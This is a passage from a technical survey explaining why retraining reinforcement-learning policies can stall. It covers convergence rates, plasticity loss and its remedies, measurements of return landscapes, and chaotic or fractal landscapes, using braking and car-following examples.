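Their theorem gives no rate. In 2020, Mei, Xiao and colleagues showed that with exact gradients, the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t, the number of updates. The braking example shows where the 1/t comes from. Let δ be the shortfall when the probability of braking is close to 1. The slope is then about δ, so each update changes the weight by about αδ, where α is the step size. The probability changes by about δ times as much as the weight, so each update reduces the shortfall by about αδ². After many updates, δ is therefore about 1/(αt). Starting from even odds with α = 0.1, the shortfall is about 0.011 after 1,000 updates and 0.001 after 10,000.

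The 1/t rate rules out a permanent trap, but retraining can still take impractically long because of the constant in that rate. The constant depends on the lowest probability that the policy gives to an optimal action at any point in the search, and a starting policy may have learned to avoid that action almost completely. If the braking policy starts out braking once in a million tries, it needs about 10 million exact updates before it brakes half the time. In some larger problems, the constant makes the convergence time exponential in the number of states.

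### Policy classes that are restricted but still safe from traps

A policy class can be free of bad local optima without containing every possible policy. Bhandari and Russo identify two conditions that together make every stationary point optimal, given adequate coverage and some smoothness.

- The class is closed under policy improvement, unlike the shared-probability class. Choosing the best action in each state, with the old policy taking over afterwards, always gives another policy in the class.
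- The one-step problem of finding that improved policy has no bad stationary points of its own.

If a policy is not optimal, an improved one exists, and the first condition guarantees that the search can represent it. The second condition then implies that the current policy's weights are not stationary for the one-step problem. At those weights, the one-step problem and the full problem have the same gradient, so the full search can't stop there either.

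*Linear quadratic control*, a standard problem in control engineering, satisfies both conditions. The next state is a linear function of the present state and action, and the cost is a quadratic function of both. The policies are also linear, with the action equal to a matrix of weights times the state. Improving any stable linear policy produces another linear policy, and the one-step cost is a bowl-shaped quadratic. The total cost has no bad stationary points, even though it is not bowl-shaped. Bhandari and Russo show the same for a seller who accepts the first offer above a threshold, with a separate threshold for each market condition.

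For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they replace closure with a weaker requirement. If the policy has separate weights for each time step, the policy class only needs to contain an optimal policy, provided that the one-step problem meets a certain condition and the starting states are broad enough. The proof works backwards from the end of the task. A policy at a stationary point must act optimally at the last step, therefore also at the step before, and so on. Training episodes must sometimes begin partway through the task so that training covers every step.

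A neural network generally satisfies closure only approximately. Bhandari and Russo measure the gap with ε, the largest average error in the network's representation of an improved policy. Any stationary point then has an average cost per step within κε/(1 − γ) of the best, where κ is a measure of coverage similar to the mismatch. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 10, an error of only 0.001 in the total future cost allows a shortfall of 1 per step, which is the whole range if every step costs between 0 and 1. The bound is useful only for networks much more accurate than this, and it also assumes that fitting the network to the improved policy has no bad local optima.

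### Very wide networks

*Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2019) extends the position to actual neural networks with sampled gradients. The policy network has two layers, and only the first is trained. A second network of the same shape estimates the value of each action. Both networks start from the same random weights. After each update, the method pulls the weights back if they are further than a distance R from their starting values.

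The problem is tractable because the layer is wide. When a limited total movement is spread across many units, each unit moves very little, and few switch between active and inactive. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, with features fixed by the random initialization. Wang and colleagues prove that the search approaches a stationary point and that, under regularity conditions, such a point is globally optimal up to the limits of what the two networks can represent.

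The required width is far beyond any real network. To guarantee that the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T policy updates, the width must grow in proportion to T⁸·R¹⁸. Ignoring constant factors, 100 updates with R = 2 would need about 2.6 × 10²¹ units. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to real networks, though they may well behave better than the bound suggests, since it is only a sufficient condition.

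The result also fits retraining poorly, because its proof requires the weights to stay close to a random start that the two networks share. In retraining, the policy's starting weights come from earlier training, which may have moved them much further from their random start, and the features they encode reflect the old task.

### Connected sets of good policies

A *superlevel set* contains all policies whose return is at least some level λ. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove that this set is connected for every λ, meaning that a continuous path joins any two policies in the set without the return dropping below λ along the way.

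For policies that choose freely in each state, they give the path explicitly. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the long-run shares of time that policies π₁ and π₂ spend in state s. For α between 0 and 1, the intermediate policy is

π_α(a|s) = [α·μ₁(s)·π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)·μ₂(s)·π₂(a|s)] / [α·μ₁(s) + (1 − α)·μ₂(s)]

The formula averages the two policies in each state, giving more weight to the one that visits the state more often. The intermediate policy's long-run frequencies of states and actions are therefore a plain average of those of π₁ and π₂, and so is its long-run reward per step.

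In the two-state problem, a policy that goes right with probability 0.1 in both states costs 1.17 per step in the long run, and one that goes right with probability 0.9 costs 0.37. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.5 in both states, at a cost of 1.25, which is worse than either. The formula with α = 1/2 instead gives a policy that goes right with probability 0.18 in the left state and 0.82 in the right state. It costs 0.77, exactly halfway between the two. The path avoids the higher cost by leaving the class of policies that use the same probability in both states.

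If π₁ is optimal and π₂ is a faulty starting policy, the return rises at a constant rate along the path from π₂ to π₁. The slope at π₂ is therefore positive in at least one direction, so π₂ can't be a stationary point. This argument reaches the same conclusion as Agarwal and colleagues, but it relies on a strong assumption about coverage, which the "always left" policy violates: every policy must visit every state in the long run, without falling into a fixed cycle.

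Zeng and colleagues then extend connectedness to the weights of a neural network. This rules out a lower peak with lower ground all around it, because such a peak would be cut off from the best policies at its own height. It does not rule out other places where a gradient search can stop. Their example is a volcano-shaped function,

g(x, y) = −(x² + y²)² + 4(x² + y²)

The function reaches its highest value, 4, on a circular rim of radius √2. The points above any height form either a disc or a ring, and both are connected. Yet the gradient is zero at the centre of the crater, where the value is 0. A search that starts exactly there will not move, although any disturbance will send it up towards the rim.

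Gradient domination does not imply connectedness either. Zeng and colleagues describe a function on a rectangle that has two equally high, separate peaks and no other point with zero gradient. (The pass between the peaks lies on the edge of the rectangle, where the gradient points outwards, so a search confined to the rectangle could still halt there.) Retraining a policy requires the search to find a good route, and connectedness concerns only whether one exists. Gradient domination concerns whether the search can stop at a bad point.

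Their network theorem also requires the first layer to have at least twice as many units as there are states, which they acknowledge is impractical for large state spaces. If the car-following controller's four inputs each took 100 distinct values, there would be 100 million states, and the first layer would need at least 200 million units.

### Which assumptions a deployed controller meets

The car-following controller of Kumar and colleagues meets the easier assumptions. Its rewards are bounded and discounted, and it trains in a simulator that could start an episode at any combination of speeds and gaps.

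Engineers therefore have some control over coverage, and can improve it, for example, by restarting from past failures. But the mismatch depends on where an optimal policy would go, which nobody knows beforehand. Spreading the starts evenly covers every state, but it can make the limit on training time very large, because that limit grows with the square of the ratio D. With 100 million states, each is the start of one episode in 100 million, so if an optimal policy spends 1% of its time in one of them, D is a million. On a real road, engineers can't choose the starts so freely, because they would have to create dangerous situations deliberately.

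Full observation is harder to achieve. The controller can't tell a dry road from an icy one, and widening the network won't change that. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether connectedness generally holds under partial observation. It can fail for policies without memory, as in the shared-probability version of the two-state problem, where the policies with a cost of at most 6 have θ either below about 0.09 or above about 0.56. Better sensors or a memory of recent inputs would bring the controller closer to full observation, but it would then have to cover many more distinguishable situations.

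Sampled gradients are a smaller problem in principle. Bhandari and Russo note that, under standard conditions and with suitably shrinking steps, most searches using noisy gradients converge to the same limits as those using exact gradients. The important condition is that the samples include the relevant states often enough. Small batches will usually miss rare states, just as they miss rare crashes.

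Even if a controller met every assumption, the theorems would guarantee only a near-optimal average return, and a rare crash barely lowers that average. To rule out such crashes, the engineers would need a smaller ε or a larger penalty for crashing, and the upper bound on training time grows 100-fold for each tenfold improvement in relative accuracy.

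## The case that retraining stalls for reasons other than local optima

Retraining can stall even when slightly different policies would do better. The policy may almost never select the action that would improve its return, or earlier training may have left the network hard to change. In either case, the return curve flattens, much as it would at a poor local optimum.

### How long a committed policy takes to change

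A *committed* policy gives almost all its probability to one action. In the braking example, the slope is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of braking. Suppose the weight moves continuously at a speed equal to this slope. The probability p then changes p(1 − p) times as fast as the weight, so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

Integrating 1/(p²(1 − p)²) from a starting probability p₀ up to 1/2 gives the time needed to reach even odds:

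T = 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2·ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)

The wait is about 13 time units from p₀ = 0.1 and about 1,013 from p₀ = 0.001. With a step size of 0.1, one unit corresponds to ten updates. For small p₀ the first term dominates, so making the better action ten times rarer makes the wait roughly ten times longer.

During most of that wait, the search appears to make no progress. Starting from 0.001, the probability of braking rises only to 0.002 in the first 500 units and takes about 1,000 units to reach 0.1. It then reaches 0.5 in another 13 units. An engineer who stopped the run halfway would see that the average reward had risen by 0.001, and could easily conclude that the search had reached a local optimum.

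Those figures assume exact gradients. When the gradient is estimated from samples and the probability of braking is p = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 decisions contains no braking with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. Every decision in such a batch earns the same reward, so the estimated gradient is zero. The same thing happens when all of a language model's sampled answers get the same score.

A well-trained starting policy likewise gives high probability to the actions that the old reward favoured. In the braking example, swapping the two rewards exactly reverses the sign of dp/dt, so returning to even odds takes as long as the original training took to move away from them.

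### Exponential time with exact gradients

When a task has many states, such delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed problems where the search is extremely slow under conditions that look favourable. It has exact gradients, it starts with equal probabilities for all actions, and its episodes begin in every state equally often. No state offers more than three actions. For discount factors above 0.96 and a large enough number of states S, the number of updates needed is at least a constant times

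(1/η)·S^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

where η is the step size, which must be small, and c is another constant. That many updates only bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter, sits in the exponent of an exponent.

The hard problem is a chain of states. An action's value depends on how well the policy acts in later states, so slow learning in one state delays learning in others. Li and colleagues show that the first two main states each take at least S/η updates to learn, and that each later one takes at least about the 1.5th power of the number taken by the state two places before it. Ignoring constants, if the first state took a million updates, the third would take at least a billion and the fifth at least 30 trillion.

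Agarwal and colleagues' convergence theorem still applies to this chain, so the search would eventually reach the best return. The delay comes from the update rule, since the number of updates that natural policy gradient needs, given exact advantages, doesn't depend on the number of states. Poor coverage isn't the cause, because every state is a starting state. However, Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard, and their theorem doesn't show how often real tasks resemble it.

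### A changed update that escapes faster

Retraining can even make a committed policy more committed at first. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why, using a choice between three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If a policy takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.94 and 0.05, its average reward is 0.861, so their advantages are 0.139, 0.039 and −0.761. Under the exact gradient, each action's softmax score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. The best action's score therefore rises at 0.0014 and the second-best's at 0.0367, 26 times as fast.

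Nearly all of the second-best action's rise comes from penalizing the worst action. When the update lowers the worst action's score, it raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the action the policy already prefers gets most of the increase.

Mei and Osband study a modified update, the *delightful policy gradient*, which multiplies each action's term by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on the advantage times −log π(a|s), a measure of how unlikely the action was. Unlikely actions keep most of their influence if they turn out well and lose most of it if they turn out badly. In the limiting version, actions with a negative advantage drop out of the update. In the three-action example, the best action's score then rises at 0.00101 and the second-best's at 0.00089, so the policy immediately starts moving in the right direction.

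They tested the method on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. They first trained the network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then retrained it for 10,000 steps with either the ordinary gradient or the delightful gradient. Over 100 runs per setting, the ordinary gradient's final error rose steadily with the length of the bad training, while the delightful gradient's error stayed flat. The bad training had therefore not destroyed the network's ability to learn, since the delightful gradient could still recover from it.

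The speed-up has limits. Mei and Osband's bound on the escape time grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the preferred action's probability to the best action's. But the bound is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all actions other than the preferred one, so it is still very large for a policy that almost never tries anything else. In the two-action braking example, the change brings no speed-up because nearly all of the slope already comes from the rare successes. Reweighting also can't help with an action that is missing from the samples.

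The method can also settle on a worse policy than the ordinary gradient does. In Mei and Osband's counterexample, two equally likely situations share one probability p of taking a risky action, which earns 10 in the first situation and −100 in the second. The safe action earns 0 in both. The expected reward is therefore −45p, and the ordinary gradient correctly drives p to 0. The limiting version of the delightful gradient discards the −100 term because its advantage is negative, and it settles at p = 1/11, where the expected reward is about −4.1. A driving policy that receives the same inputs on dry and icy roads faces the same problem, so the method could leave it driving dangerously.

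### When the network itself is hard to change

*AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) defines a network as having lost *plasticity* if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. This definition concerns the weights, which can differ between two networks that behave identically.

A single *rectified linear unit*, which passes on a positive input and outputs 0 otherwise, can show this. Let the braking policy's score be u·max(0, v), with two trainable weights u and v. At u = 1 and v = −1, the unit outputs 0, so the score is 0 and the policy brakes half the time. A small change to either weight leaves the score at 0, so the gradient is zero. At u = 0 and v = 1, the score is also 0, so the policy behaves identically, but the gradient with respect to u is 0.25 and the policy can learn to brake.

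Researchers call a unit *dormant* if its average output, relative to the average for its layer, is below a small threshold. A common repair gives the unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, much like the change from the first setting to the second. The repair barely affects behaviour, because the unit was contributing little. (A search that makes large random changes to the weights, such as an evolution strategy, could also wake the unit.)

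Another warning sign is a falling *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's outputs across many states. As it falls, the layer distinguishes fewer states and passes less information to later layers.

Retraining may also stall because gradients shrink. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods that store past experience in a buffer and fit a network to all of it. After k rounds of data collection, the newest round makes up only 1/k of the buffer. If the network already fits the older data and its training targets stay fixed, the gradient at the start of each round therefore shrinks like 1/k. The paper's remedy is to sample recent data more often, with a weight that falls linearly with age. This improved average scores by 13.7% to 30.1% in simulated control tasks and Atari games, while favouring older data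 did worse than sampling uniformly.

That experiment supports the claim about data, but it doesn't show that the network was damaged. If new data are a small share of the total, their gradient will be small in an undamaged network too.

### Causes and symptoms

Researchers disagree about which of these signs cause the loss of plasticity and which only accompany it. Maheshwari and colleagues write that the precise cause remains unknown and that no proposed explanation holds consistently across settings.

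Counting dormant units, for example, works poorly in newer networks. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared each unit's output with the size of its gradient in a network with skip connections and normalisation layers. Resetting units with low outputs missed many that had stopped learning and erased others that were still learning well. They propose resetting the units with the smallest gradients instead. When they trained a simulated dog to walk, performance fell as they left a larger share of these units in place. Small gradients are therefore a better guide to where learning has stopped, but the experiments do not show why the gradients became small.

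Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured plasticity, a network's ability to learn. At intervals during training, they added random offsets to a network's current outputs and recorded how much of the resulting error a fixed amount of extra training could remove. They trained agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy alongside a network that estimates the value of each action, and added noise to the agents' observations. On a task with a running four-legged robot, most of the runs that failed had very low plasticity. On an easier two-legged running task, noise made the networks more plastic on average, and higher plasticity went with slightly worse final scores.

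In the hardest condition, with strong noise on the four-legged task, the value estimates of plain SAC grew without limit and training never recovered. This suggests that low plasticity may itself be a symptom of another problem. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that keeping value estimates stable matters more in such settings than preventing gradual plasticity loss. They also found that the worst plasticity loss came very early in training, which doesn't fit the explanation that networks simply lose plasticity as they are trained for longer.

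For continuous actions such as acceleration, another explanation is that commitment itself reduces plasticity. PPO usually draws such an action from a bell curve whose centre comes from the network and whose spread, σ, is a separate parameter that is small in a committed policy. If a car brakes at −1 metre per second squared on average with a spread of 0.1, full braking at −4 is 30 standard deviations away, and the policy will never try it. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, under certain conditions, the typical gradient grows at least like 1/σ as σ shrinks, and the sharpest curvature like 1/σ². The gradients therefore explode rather than vanish, and steps of the usual size overshoot.

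Grieco and colleagues then tested whether widening the spread was enough to restore learning. They trained a simulated seven-joint robot arm to reach target positions, locked its first joint, and continued training for 500 iterations. Across 30 runs, resetting σ to its initial value of 1 solved the new task within 100 iterations and did much better than continuing with the old spread. On a real arm, with one trained policy per method and 50 targets, the average score was 0.045 after a reset and about −0.01 without one.

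Resetting σ did not change the network's weights, so they could still learn. But the starting policies came from training that had already reset σ every 500 iterations, which may have kept the weights in better condition than ordinary training would. The result also applies only to PPO with Gaussian policies.

### Copying the old behaviour into a fresh network

The most direct remedy for damaged weights is to replace them all, but performance collapses if the new network acts before it has relearned the task, which would be unacceptable in a real car. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this by keeping two networks. One acts while the other trains on the recorded experience. At fixed intervals they switch roles, and the network that had been acting restarts from random weights. On four simulated tasks, each with two amounts of training per step, average performance over training was about 38%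 higher than with plain SAC and 12% higher than with ordinary resets.

REFIT, from Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the old behaviour and replaces the weights. It applies to policies that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue by interacting with the environment:

1. Train the original policy on the dataset for a million steps.
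2. Create a fresh network of the same shape and freeze a random half of the units in each layer.
3. Train the remaining units for 100,000 steps to reproduce the original policy's average action in each state in the dataset.
4. Unfreeze everything and continue training in the environment for 300,000 steps, keeping the old value networks.

Huang and colleagues first tested whether long pre-training is linked to poor adaptation. They pre-trained policies on a maze task for 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 million steps, with 20 runs either in total or per setting. All four groups scored about equally well before interaction began, but longer pre-training left fewer active units. Policies pre-trained for 1 or 2 million steps then improved very little, while those with shorter pre-training kept improving. Performance was better with REFIT at every pre-training length.

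Across 16 simulated tasks, REFIT raised the total score by 35.4% when combined with implicit Q-learning (IQL) and by 20.3% with calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), two methods that train a policy on learned estimates of each action's value. A quarter of the gain with IQL came from one puzzle task, where the score rose from 25.3 to 98.6.

To separate the ingredients, Huang and colleagues compared four ways to begin the interactive phase with IQL, using five runs per task:

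| Starting point for further training | Total over six tasks | Half-cheetah, random data | Medium ant maze, "play" data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 362.0 | 13.8 | 76.2 |
| Fresh random weights | 401.6 | 38.6 | 71.2 |
| Fresh weights with copied behaviour | 445.4 | 45.7 | 83.5 |
| The same, with half the units frozen during copying (REFIT) | 471.7 | 46.3 | 86.6 |

The fresh network also starts with a wider spread of actions, so Grieco and colleagues' explanation for PPO might apply here too. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying the old spread into the new network. The total over four tasks fell only from 272.1 to 267.7, compared with 209.7 for the old weights, so wider exploration accounts for little of the gain in these tasks.

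### Whether the obstacle lies in the weights or the behaviour

Retraining a copy of the policy that has the same behaviour but different weights can test why the original stalled. The expected return depends on the weights only through the policy's behaviour. If every slightly different behaviour were worse, the copy would be stuck too, since small changes to its weights would change its behaviour only slightly. So if the copy improves under small updates and the original doesn't, better behaviours must have been close by, and the obstacle lay in the original's weights.

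The medium ant maze supports this reading most clearly. Retraining there went worse from fresh random weights than from the old weights, so the old behaviour was worth keeping, but copying that behaviour into fresh weights worked better than keeping the old ones. The half-cheetah result is weaker evidence because most of the gain came without copying anything. It shows that starting again helped, but it provides little evidence about the old behaviour.

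The copies are also approximate. REFIT matches average actions on states in the dataset, so the new network may act differently on other states and collect different experience. REFIT also lowered some scores. With Cal-QL, the score on the half-cheetah task with medium-quality data fell from 65.3 to 51.1. The reward stayed the same throughout, whereas an engineer who retrains an unsafe controller usually changes the reward.

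Huang and colleagues' illustration with a two-peaked reward is harder to interpret. The dataset covered only the lower peak, and IQL stayed near it while REFIT moved beyond it. A narrow policy centred on the lower peak is at a local optimum of behaviour, whatever weights produce it, so fresh weights alone shouldn't move it off that peak. REFIT also resets the policy's spread by default, and wider sampling may explain the escape in this case.

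Even if a perfect copy of the policy improved, the old weights could still be at a local optimum. The rectified unit at u = 1 and v = −1 is at a local optimum by definition, because no small change to its weights improves the return, even though a policy that brakes slightly more often would be better. Damaged weights can therefore be at a local optimum themselves. Huang and colleagues tracked active units, weight sizes and effective rank, but they did not measure the return at weights close to the old ones, which would be necessary to tell whether the return was flat there or rising slowly.

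## What measurements of high-dimensional return landscapes show

The traps in the earlier examples involve one or two weights, but a real policy network has thousands or millions. According to an old argument, bad local optima should be rare in so large a space. A stationary point is a local maximum only if the return doesn't curve upwards in any direction from it. If the return were equally likely to curve up or down in each of n directions, independently of the others, it would curve down in all of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for two weights and about one in a million for 20.

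Dauphin and colleagues argued in 2014 that most of the points where neural network training stalls are saddle points. They drew on results from statistical physics about random functions. In those functions, a stationary point far below the best value almost always has many upward directions, and the few local maxima have values close to the best.

The argument depends on the random model, and it covers only the number of stationary points, not where a search ends. Suppose the return is a sum of 20 terms, each depending on one weight and each having a low hill, a valley and a higher hill. The return then has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) stationary points, of which 2²⁰ (about a million) are local maxima, so saddle points outnumber local maxima by thousands to one. But an uphill search moves away from saddle points and takes each weight to the top of whichever hill it started on. If each weight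 is equally likely to start on either hill, the search reaches the best point about once in a million attempts.

Extra weights also don't always give a policy extra choices. In the two-state problem with a shared probability θ, a network with a million weights still has only one θ if it receives the same input in both states. The trap at θ = 0 is at the edge of the permitted range, where the return falls in the only available direction, so counting upward curves cannot detect it. Measurements are needed to find out whether real policies have such traps.

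### What a two-dimensional slice can hide

To measure a return landscape, researchers usually start from a trained policy with weights θ and pick two random directions in weight space. They lay a grid over the plane through θ spanned by these directions, run the policy at each grid point for many episodes, and plot the average returns as a surface.

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, did this for 27 common tasks, from balancing a pole to Atari games. They rescaled each random direction so that its component for each unit had the same length as that unit's weight vector. Without this rescaling, a network with small weights would look more sensitive than an equivalent one with large weights. Most of their grids had 31 × 31 points with 200,000 time steps at each, or 192 million time steps per picture.

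Even a perfectly accurate slice can miss directions in which the return increases. At a stationary point in a space of a million weights, for example, 999,990 directions might curve downwards with strength 1 and ten upwards with strength 100. The curvature along a random direction is close to the average over all directions, here −0.999, and typically varies by only about 0.0005 between random directions. Almost every slice would therefore show a smooth, round hilltop.

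*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) reports almost spherical optima around trained policies, and many more separate peaks when the search adjusts a fixed sequence of joint torques instead of a policy. These reassuring pictures are hard to interpret because a random slice of a very high-dimensional hill tends to look round whatever the hill's true shape.

Apparent bumps in a return landscape can also come from noise. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) found fewer false optima for a slowly walking simulated cheetah when a separate low-level controller handled the joints, but it averaged only ten episodes per grid point, so some of these optima may not be real. Summary numbers also depend on how researchers define them. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), the region in which a policy keeps working after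 random weight changes was 2.2 to 5.7 times as wide for an evolution strategy as for PPO, depending on the definition of width.

Despite these limits, Sullivan and colleagues' surfaces differ between easy and hard tasks. The surfaces for simple balancing tasks have broad peaks or plateaus that often fill the whole plot. Those for games that rarely give a reward have large flat areas and are very noisy elsewhere. The flat areas fit the view that retraining stalls for lack of a signal.

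Sullivan and colleagues also point to nearby peaks that training had missed in Montezuma's Revenge, Solaris and Venture, but noise in the return estimates weakens this evidence. In Montezuma's Revenge, the standard error averaged 65% of the mean return. If the true surface were flat and the errors followed a bell curve, the highest of 961 points would still appear about three times the average.

They repeated the procedure 18 times with new random seeds on four tasks, and the surfaces looked very similar each time. This is weak evidence against the idea that the starting weights determine where training ends up. But slices of different regions can look alike, and all 18 policies began from fresh random weights rather than from an already trained behaviour.

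### Cliffs along the gradient

Training steps follow the estimated gradient, which a random slice almost never contains. At checkpoints throughout training, Sullivan and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient from a million time steps and measured the return along it. In almost every task, they found occasional *cliffs*, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply.

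When one car follows another, shortening the gap might raise the reward gradually, until the gap is too short for the leader's hardest braking and a collision suddenly reduces the reward by 50. Such jumps are more likely in tasks that end at a failure. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that stopping an episode when a simulated humanoid falls adds discontinuities to the landscape, because a tiny change in one weight can determine whether the episode continues.

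To test whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues chose 12 checkpoints where the return fell by at least half within a short distance along the gradient, and 12 where it didn't. From each, they trained for 2,048 time steps with PPO and with A2C, an older policy gradient method that doesn't clip its updates. They tried eight combinations of step size and batch length. With A2C, the return fell at the cliff checkpoints under all eight combinations, by 0.3% to 8.5%, and rose at the other checkpoints under seven, by up to 4.4%.

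PPO's return changed by no more than 0.4% in either group. Sullivan and colleagues take this to explain PPO's success, but PPO also gained almost nothing at the safe checkpoints, so it may have avoided the cliffs mainly because it barely changed the policy's parameters. They acknowledge that many of the settings were deliberately poor and that the test doesn't identify which part of PPO helps.

A cliff is not a local optimum, because the gradient in front of it is nonzero and a short enough step along it would raise the return. Retraining that fails at a cliff fails because its steps are too long, which supports the third position.

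### Policies with equal returns and unequal risks

A policy's current return is a poor predictor of its return after the next update. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) found that popular algorithms for continuous control pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns.

They measure this with the *post-update return distribution*. From one set of weights, they draw many batches of experience, make one separate update with each, and record the return of every resulting policy. Suppose two policies both earn 1,000. Updates to the first always give a return between 950 and 1,050, while updates to the second give 1,050 in 95% of cases and 50 in the other 5%. Both average about 1,000 after an update, but each update to the second policy has a one-in-20 chance of ruining it.

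Rahn and colleagues also developed a procedure that finds simple paths in weight space out of these noisy regions, towards policies that withstand updates better. A policy in such a region is therefore not necessarily trapped there. A more stable policy may lie nearby, but ordinary training doesn't favour it because expected return alone doesn't reward stability.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, try to reach the safer regions without the cost of testing many updates at every step. Their method trains a network to predict the whole distribution of future returns from a state. It then lowers the advantage where that distribution is lopsided or has heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are unusually common. They trained policies for four simulated robots with ten random seeds each and measured the standard deviation of the return after an update:

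| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates with a bad tail | Penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| Half-cheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty cut the spread by about 75% for the hopper and the walker, at similar returns, but widened it by 56% for the half-cheetah. Jabs and colleagues expected an exception of this kind because they argue that PPO becomes unstable when its value estimates fail to track the swings in actual returns, and the half-cheetah had the closest match, with a correlation of 0.74. The results suggest this explanation is right, but four tasks are too few to establish it. The ant and the hopper had almost the same correlation, 0.49 and 0.50, yet the penalty narrowed the ant's spread by only 27%.

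These results are more relevant to how reliable retraining is than to where it ends. A developer who chooses a checkpoint only by its return may choose one that the next round of retraining is likely to damage.

### Landscapes with no slope at all

The theorem that gradient search finds a stationary point and the theorems that stationary points are optimal all assume that the gradient exists. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* that it may not exist in a *chaotic* system, where tiny differences grow exponentially over time. The standard example of such a system is a pendulum with two joints.

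Suppose two runs begin a small distance δ apart and the distance grows like δ·e^(λt). The growth rate λ is called the *Lyapunov exponent*. After about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps, the runs have nothing to do with each other. The rewards from then on carry a total weight of γ^T/(1 − γ), so the two returns can differ by about

δ^(−ln γ/λ) / (1 − γ)

A small change in a policy's weights has the same effect, because it soon puts the system in a slightly different state. If the exponent −ln γ/λ is below 1, the change in return divided by δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks, and then the return has no slope at that point. With γ = 0.99, this can happen whenever differences between states grow by more than about 1% per step.

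If differences between runs double at every step and γ = 0.9, the exponent is 0.15. Shrinking the change in the weights by a factor of a million only reduces the possible change in return to about 12% of its original size. With γ = 0.99, the possible change is still about 82% of its original size. A shorter effective horizon makes the landscape smoother because it gives less weight to the steps after the runs diverge.

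Wang and colleagues tested real tasks by perturbing a policy's weights by random amounts and recording how quickly the variation in return shrank as the perturbations got smaller. For a simple pendulum, it shrank at the rate expected of a differentiable function. For the two-joint pendulum, the estimated exponent for this rate was 0.43 with γ = 0.9. The return of a one-legged hopping robot, plotted along the estimated gradient, looked almost like a straight line at γ = 0.8 and completely jagged at γ = 0.99.

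The policies in these tests had random weights and took no random actions, so the results don't describe trained policies directly. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the roughness: if every state had the same reward, the landscape would be flat however chaotic the system. Wang and colleagues note that the return is provably smooth when episodes have a fixed length and the dynamics are differentiable. Even then, if a small difference doubles 100 times during an episode, a slope may describe the return only for weight changes of around 10⁻³⁰.

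In a truly fractal landscape, the dispute over local optima is pointless, because knowing that a search stopped at one would not help in judging how good the policy is. A continuous function of one weight that has no slope anywhere has a local maximum in every interval, however short, so almost any setting of the weight is very close to a local optimum.

### How random actions smooth the landscape

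Policy gradient methods nevertheless work on many such tasks. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute this to the randomness of the actions. When a policy draws its action from a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, the search works with action values averaged over that curve. This average obeys the same equation as heat spreading through a metal bar, so sharp differences in value are smoothed out first, as sharp differences in temperature are in the bar.

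The averaging multiplies a ripple of the form cos(kz), where z is the action, by e^(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, a ripple that repeats every 0.6 units (k = 10) shrinks to about four millionths of its height, while one that repeats every 6 units (k = 1) keeps 88%. So the search follows the broad hills rather than the fine structure.

It also misses good policies on narrow peaks. Under the same averaging, a bell-shaped spike of height 1 and width 0.01 shrinks to 0.02, while a hill of height 0.5 and width 1 shrinks only to 0.45. The search will favor the hill, although the spike was twice as high before averaging.

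Wang and colleagues saw both effects when they trained the hopping robot to stand, using four values of the spread σ and five random seeds for each. Training was stable at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, but not at 0.005, where too much roughness remained, or at 5. In these runs, the landscape was jagged around the starting policy but smooth around the successfully trained policy, so a jagged landscape at the start does not mean that learning will fail.

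The other test used a flat, two-propeller drone that must apply equal thrust on both sides or flip over. Policy gradient training started from the optimal controller, but the return collapsed after one round and never recovered. Further training can make an optimal policy worse even without a faulty reward or a bad local optimum, because the search climbs the averaged landscape, where the optimal controller isn't at a peak. The drone isn't chaotic, so narrow optima can cause this problem outside chaotic systems too.

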